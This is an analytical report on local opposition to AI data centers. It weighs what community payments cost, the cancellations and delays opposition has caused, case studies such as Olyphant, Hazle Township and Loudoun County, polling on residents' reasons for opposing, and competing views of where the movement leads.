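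A generous offer in one town can also raise what other towns demand. Suppose a company plans 20 sites of 1 GW each and adds $100 million to its offer in one town. If the other 19 towns demand the same, the increase costs $2 billion in total. That is a good reason to resist the first demand, but $2 billion is the cost of only about four months' delay at one site. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 GW by 2032. Paying Olyphant's rate on all of it would cost about $27 billion, less than 0.4% of the capital cost.

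Payments to households are a bigger burden for smaller AI companies because the total depends on the number of neighbors, not the size of the data center. The $45 million in checks for Hazle would be 0.1% of the cost of a 1 GW campus but 1.1% of the cost of a 100 MW one. Smaller companies also have more trouble raising money. Shares in CoreWeave, Lancaster's first tenant, lost almost a quarter of their value in one week in October 2026 as investors reassessed the risks of AI infrastructure. If large payments became normal, the biggest companies could end up with more of the good sites.

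Even the biggest companies have less spare cash than they did. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion left after capital expenditure over the past year, down 70% from the year before. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. The four companies could still easily pay for every local offer in the table, but they have more reason to care about a permanent increase in costs across all their sites.

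### Capacity lost, moved or delayed

Opposition has led developers to cancel a meaningful amount of planned capacity, though only a small part of what they have proposed. In 2025 they dropped 25 projects totaling 4.7 GW because of local opposition, according to the Heatmap data in Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025*. Nearly 6 GW of new capacity opened that year, a record, and the research firm Sightline told Axios in February that 2026 was on track to exceed it.

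Cancellations grew much faster in 2026. Heatmap put them at $260 billion or more by the end of September, half of it in the third quarter. That would be about 6 GW at $41 billion per gigawatt, but it could be 19 GW if the announced sums covered only buildings and power. The true total may be higher, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. It could also be lower, since McLaren reports that Relae's estimate for the third quarter was only half of Heatmap's.

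The cancelled projects are a small fraction of the 276 GW that ABI Research counted in planning, but Bernstein analysts consider only about 35% of the US pipeline credible. The industry lost very little if opponents mostly stopped weak projects, but if they stopped credible ones, the loss is more serious than that small fraction suggests.

Some data center construction has probably moved. Texas had no cancellations from local opposition in 2025, according to Gizmodo. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* reports that opponents have helped halt or delay more than a quarter of that state's 90-plus projects. The difference gave developers a reason to prefer Texas, though it doesn't show that any particular project moved there. Texas may also be getting harder to build in, since Heatmap's October article mentions projects there stalled by a state-level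 moratorium.

Developers could go abroad too. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay drops the United States from second to fifth among ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. But moving abroad doesn't always avoid opposition. Google recently had to halt work on two data centers in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

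The evidence of delay is better. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expected new ways of supplying power to shorten data center development times. But its analyst Helen Kou told Latitude Media in early 2026 that the time had not changed at any stage, from early planning to operation. Developers blamed grid connections and local obstacles such as permitting. Opposition may therefore have offset some of the time companies saved elsewhere, but Kou's data can't separate delays caused by opposition from the wait for power.

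Microsoft has warned investors that "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" could delay its infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). In October it cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, or about 3%, because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Fitzgerald doesn't say whether local opposition caused any of that. Companies also have little spare capacity to fall back on, since only 1% of data center capacity was vacant in 2025, according to Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom*.

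The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This growth matters more for frontier AI than the number of cancelled projects, because companies need only a few very large sites for training. Still, current openings are a poor measure of the effect of recent opposition. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues estimate that a US data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, so many sites opening in 2026 got approval around 2024. The Uptime Institute finds that opponents typically stop projects much earlier, during land purchases, zoning and planning. If the cancellations of 2026 reduce total capacity, the shortfall should appear mainly from 2028 onward.

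## What the cases share and where they differ

Concessions cost so little compared with a large data center that companies could afford to offer much more. Whether larger offers would end the opposition depends on what people object to and who can accept on their behalf.

### Ten cases compared

In the table, "partly" means the people who decided lived or paid bills in the affected area, but those with the most to lose had no separate say.

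| Case | Main grievance | Offer | Who could say yes | Did they bear the harm? | Did the deal bind others? | Did opposition continue? | Did the project go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfenschiessen | Nuclear waste | Yearly payments to the village, free power for the canton | Village voters, then cantonal voters | Villagers yes, most others less | No, the canton overruled the village | Yes | No |
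| Maine power line | Forest corridor, distrust of the utility | $258 million | State regulators | Partly | Only the groups that signed | Yes, it won a referendum | Yes, about three years late |
| Hazle Township | Home values, noise, distrust | $165 million, including household checks | Township officials | Partly | No deal yet | Yes | Undecided |
| Olyphant | Generators, school safety | $101 million | Borough council | Partly | The borough, but not its residents | Yes | Needs final approval |
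| Project Blue, Tucson | Water, power use | Recycled water, later a cooling system that needs little | City council (refused), then Pima County | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, outside the city |
| Loudoun County | Noise, power lines, closeness to homes | About $1.1 billion a year in taxes | County supervisors, for all new sites only since 2025 | Partly | No | Yes, it grew | Yes, but new applications are paused |
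| AEP Ohio's tariff | Electricity bills | Minimum charges for data centers | State utility commission | Partly | New data centers, but not ratepayers | Yes, over capacity prices | Yes |
| xAI, Memphis and Southaven | Air pollution, noise | A substation and a water recycling plant | County and state regulators | Partly | No | Yes, in court | Yes |
| Anthropic and authors | Use of books without permission | $1.5 billion | Three authors and their lawyers, with a judge's approval | The authors did | Yes, all class members who didn't opt out | Yes, against other companies and in politics | Yes |
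| National pledges | Bills, water, secrecy | Promises to pay for power and disclose more | Nobody | – | No | Yes, in 40 of 41 local votes | Mostly |

Opponents kept fighting in all ten cases, but companies went ahead in seven. Only the Swiss voters stopped a project for good.

The standard of continued opposition is easy to meet, because one active group is enough. These cases are also well known because people fought over them, and a town that accepted compensation and lost interest would rarely make the news. The Korean city of Gyeongju voted to host a nuclear-waste repository, and it was built there, which shows that an offer can end in consent.

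Most of the deals needed only officials to agree, and everyone else stayed free to object. Anthropic's settlement was the only deal that bound people who had never agreed to it.

Cantonal voters in Switzerland and voters in Maine were offered very little per person. This partly supports the bargaining argument, since larger payments might have changed more votes. But homeowners in Loudoun save far more than these voters were offered, and opposition grew there anyway.

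### Grievances that money or a new design can remove

Money can completely settle some objections, such as those over higher electricity bills or lost royalties, because a company can repay the amount lost. Design changes can address others. A sealed cooling loop saves water, and building farther from homes reduces noise. Neither money nor design changes do much for people who distrust the company, would miss the fields it wants to build on, or object to AI itself.

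People can make the same complaint for different reasons. Someone who mentions energy use may be worried about her bill, which a credit can offset, or about climate change, which would take cleaner power to address.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data center in March 2026, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. In a separate web survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words. The table sorts their answers, using the more detailed breakdowns in the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* and Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*.

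| Reason for opposing | Share of opponents | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of water, energy, farmland and forest | 50% | Design for water, money or cleaner power for energy, neither for lost land |
| Quality of life, including property values, traffic and health | 22% | Money for property values, design for some of the rest |
| Utility bills, cost of living, public spending | About 20% | Money |
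| Noise, air, water and light pollution | 16% | Design |
| Dislike or distrust of AI | 14% | Neither |
| AI replacing workers | 12% | Neither |

The shares add up to more than 100% because people could give several reasons. Depending on how much the last two groups overlap, between 14% and 26% of opponents named at least one of those objections to AI.

Most opponents therefore mention a problem that money or engineering could at least reduce, but fixing it might not win them over. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of people who worried about the cost and availability of energy opposed a local data center, but so did 65% of those who weren't worried. If a perfect tariff removed that worry and changed nothing else, opposition might fall only from 71% to about 65%. The gap was wider for environmental worries, with opposition at 78% among people who had them and 52% among people who didn't, so better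 design might reduce opposition more than lower bills would. These are only correlations, and people who worry about the environment may also differ in how they feel about technology companies.

Many people also have several objections at once. In the University of Virginia survey, the National Security Institute gave respondents a list of five factors: quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources. Close to 80% said all five had influenced their judgment. That figure is probably too high, because people shown a list tend to agree that everything on it matters. Still, a developer who fixes the water problem may face a resident's other four concerns.

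Living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views, according to a Pew Research Center poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). If noise and water use were the main causes of opposition, neighbors should be noticeably more hostile than people who have only read about data centers. But many people who count as living nearby may be too far away to hear the data center.

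### Secrecy and the Carbon Direct study

The consulting firm Carbon Direct examined 46 American projects that local opposition had helped to cancel or stall between January 2024 and May 2026. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the most common outcome was for developers to withdraw before a formal vote, which happened in 20 cases. Another 14 projects stalled, and officials rejected seven. A typical project faced three or four kinds of complaint, and almost every project faced complaints about water.

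Secrecy was the dominant complaint in four of the seven projects that Gutierrez studied in detail. It doesn't fit neatly with complaints about money or design, because a company could have prevented it by telling people what it was doing. In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google used a company called Deep Meadow Ventures to conceal its involvement for nearly six months, until a public records request revealed it. Crowds chanted "Go away, Google!" outside the council meeting. Google withdrew its application minutes before the vote, which let it reapply after three months instead of a year.

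Disclosure helps much less once people feel deceived. In Peculiar, Missouri, opponents took each new disclosure as further proof of bad faith. OpenAI's promise to stop asking for most non-disclosure agreements could prevent this at its future sites, but it would do little for a town that has already found out about one.

A better design can also come too late or fail to address what opponents care about. A developer in San Marcos, Texas, revived a rejected project with stricter promises on water use, but the council refused it 5–2 in February 2026, after more than 130 public comments. Local people regard the spring-fed river and its aquifer as sacred, so some of them probably cared about more than how much water the project would use.

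Gutierrez claims that standard benefits agreements negotiated under permitting pressure "fail consistently". His study can't establish this because it includes only projects that ran into serious trouble. Lancaster's agreement came after demolition had begun, and the project wasn't cancelled. The study also counts Project Blue, which is now under construction. The study's outcome categories add up to 47 projects instead of 46.

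Carbon Direct also sells advice to companies, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that developers should study communities earlier and more carefully. The advice may still be right, because changing a site plan costs less before the developer buys the land, and residents have less reason to see an early offer as an attempt to buy their silence.

### Three views of where the movement leads

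Even if most opponents object to local harms, their resistance could affect the whole AI industry. The political scientist David Karpf hopes it will. In *The data center bankshot*, he admits that data centers' energy use wouldn't be among his ten greatest worries about AI, but he supports the local fights because they slow the industry down.

Karpf thinks AI is a financial bubble that lasts only while investors believe in rapid progress. "Slow the pace down, and you lose the aura of futurity," he writes. Investors would then stop paying, the bubble would burst, and the executives who now make the decisions would lose political power. After that, the public could have more say in how companies build and use AI. He argues that people use zoning because Congress and the White House won't listen to them, much as victims of fake pornography use copyright claims because websites respond to those.

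The Maine power line, Project Blue and the collapse of the Digital Gateway in Virginia support the step from opposition to delay, since opponents delayed or stopped all three projects. Anthropic and Microsoft have also warned investors about local opposition. The step from delay to financial collapse is much weaker. If customers keep paying for AI, a shortage of data centers makes the existing ones more valuable. Companies were still leasing record amounts of capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

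Karpf's plan requires delay, but it doesn't require opponents to agree about AI or even think about it. An offer that gets a site approved quickly would therefore defeat the plan at that site, even if every resident still hated the company.

Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental impact and worries about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, doubts the backlash will make AI safer. He thinks it mostly moves data centers around. By his account, companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and opponents haven't blocked any of them. If so, local bans would mainly make AI slower and more expensive for users while the most dangerous models kept improving.

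He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked data centers moved elsewhere. A one-year ban in a state with 2% of the country's new data centers would block about a week's worth of national construction, so the estimate presumably assumes that progress depends only weakly on new sites. If it depends on them strongly, a ban in Virginia or Texas would cause a much longer delay.

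Masley also fears that voters will give politicians credit for being tough on AI when they have only banned data centers, which would make it harder to pass laws on the models themselves. And if companies spread their computers across smaller sites, governments will find it harder to know where frontier training is happening. He would change his mind if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls.

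Project Blue and xAI support Masley's view that projects move. Project Blue left Tucson's jurisdiction but kept the same site, and xAI has kept its turbines running through the lawsuits. Masley's claim that companies mostly don't bother to fight local opposition is less convincing. NorthPoint and ERCOR went to court and made offers worth more than $100 million each, which suggests that they couldn't easily find equally good sites.

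Masley also thinks most opponents object to data centers and not to AI. When Heatmap asked people to explain their opposition, few mentioned anything like his own worries about advanced AI. He adds in his post on the polling that Americans view each hyperscaler favorably on balance. The University of Virginia experiment found that people judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry. This seems to contradict Masley, but both can be right, since a person can dislike the industry for threatening jobs without fearing that its models will escape human control.

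The writer and organizer Astra Taylor and the environmental advocate Saul Levin see the fights as a struggle over who controls AI. They replied in the Guardian to Holly Buck, a University at Buffalo professor who wants governments to regulate AI as a public utility. Buck opposes a moratorium because companies would send the environmental harm to places with weaker rules. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor says she likes the idea of democratic governance, but that "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control".

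Taylor sees data centers as "chokepoints" where people without money or connections can put pressure on the industry. She wants these people to be able to refuse AI in schools or as a boss, and hopes the movement will lead to regulation, green energy and a jobs guarantee. The New Republic's *Opposing data centers can save democracy* reports her view that people are frustrated partly because companies build without residents' knowledge or consent.

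If Taylor and Levin are right, a payment is much more acceptable when residents can vote on it, as they did in Gyeongju. Several other cases fit this claim well. Officials in Olyphant and Stokes County signed their deals although residents had asked them to refuse or wait. The complaints about secrecy in the Carbon Direct study are also about consent. Neither NorthPoint nor ERCOR offered residents a vote.

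But local consent gives people control over a data center but not over what a company does with AI. A town could refuse every data center and still have chatbots in its schools. To get the wider control that Taylor wants, local groups would have to agree on national demands and stay together long enough to win them.

### How a coalition loses its paid members

Suppose a coalition has 1,000 members, of whom 500 joined because of their bills, 300 because of noise and 200 because they distrust AI companies. Regulators approve a tariff that protects customers from higher bills, and the developer moves its noisy equipment away from homes. If everyone whose complaint has been resolved leaves, 200 members remain. No payment or redesign is likely to satisfy them, so the developer's next offer will achieve less than the first.

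The coalition's remaining options depend on who left. It may now have too few people to collect signatures or win a local vote. A lawsuit needs only one plaintiff, but courts usually require that the project affect that person directly. The nearest neighbors often qualify, as in the Digital Gateway case, but someone across town who dislikes AI may not. A developer worried about lawsuits should therefore pay the nearest neighbors the most, which NorthPoint's equal checks wouldn't do.

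People don't always leave an opposing coalition when they are paid, since offers like the one in Hazle ask for nothing in return. A coalition loses members more reliably when they have to promise to support the project, as the groups in Nashville's stadium deal did.

The remaining opponents' power also depends on whether they can block the project themselves. In Maine, the opponents who hadn't signed the agreement could still call a referendum, and rival energy companies paid for most of the campaign. The Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs had no comparable power over the Coastal GasLink pipeline.

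Many people might not support a local data center even if they were offered a large payment. In the University of Virginia survey, about 83% of respondents didn't support one, and half of that group said they would for $10,000 or less. If they meant it, about 41% of adults would still not support one if everyone were paid $10,000. Those payments would cost $240 million in a median-sized county.

The people who remained would tend to be richer. The median price was $10,000 for people with household incomes below $75,000 and $50,000 for those above $150,000. Wealthier members can more easily pay for lawyers and experts, so a coalition may lose many members without losing much of its money.

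Payments could also push data centers toward poorer places, as Buck fears. Of the 46 canceled projects Carbon Direct studied, only two were in areas that rank in the top fifth nationally for low-income residents. An even spread across the country might have put up to nine there. Gutierrez thinks poorer communities have fewer established organizations to lead opposition. One of the two projects was in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, where regional and national environmental groups helped residents defeat a campus with a 3,500 MW gas plant. But the study leaves out projects that went ahead, so it can't show whether other poor communities lost, accepted an offer or never had a project to oppose.

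Money may also change a coalition's politics. Teirstein and Yoder cite Data Center Watch's finding that Republican officials more often talk about tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats focus on the environment. A tariff that protects household bills might therefore satisfy more Republicans than Democrats. The remaining coalition would be easier to dismiss as partisan, as happened to the early alliance against fracking. Labor unions are already more favorable to data centers because of construction jobs, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

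Concessions have so far shown little sign of reducing opposition nationally. Heatmap found 75% opposed to a nearby data center in August 2026, and only 4% strongly in favor, down from 13% a year earlier. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives a lower figure for late November. That could be the start of a decline, but pollsters ask different questions, and one poll isn't enough to tell.

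New groups may also be joining the opposition faster than existing ones accept offers. A developer has to pay for each site separately, while opponents can copy another town's ordinance for free. TechRadar, citing Heatmap's figures, reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers. In all seven of Carbon Direct's detailed cases, the fight led to moratoriums, zoning changes or proposed state laws that also affected neighboring places.
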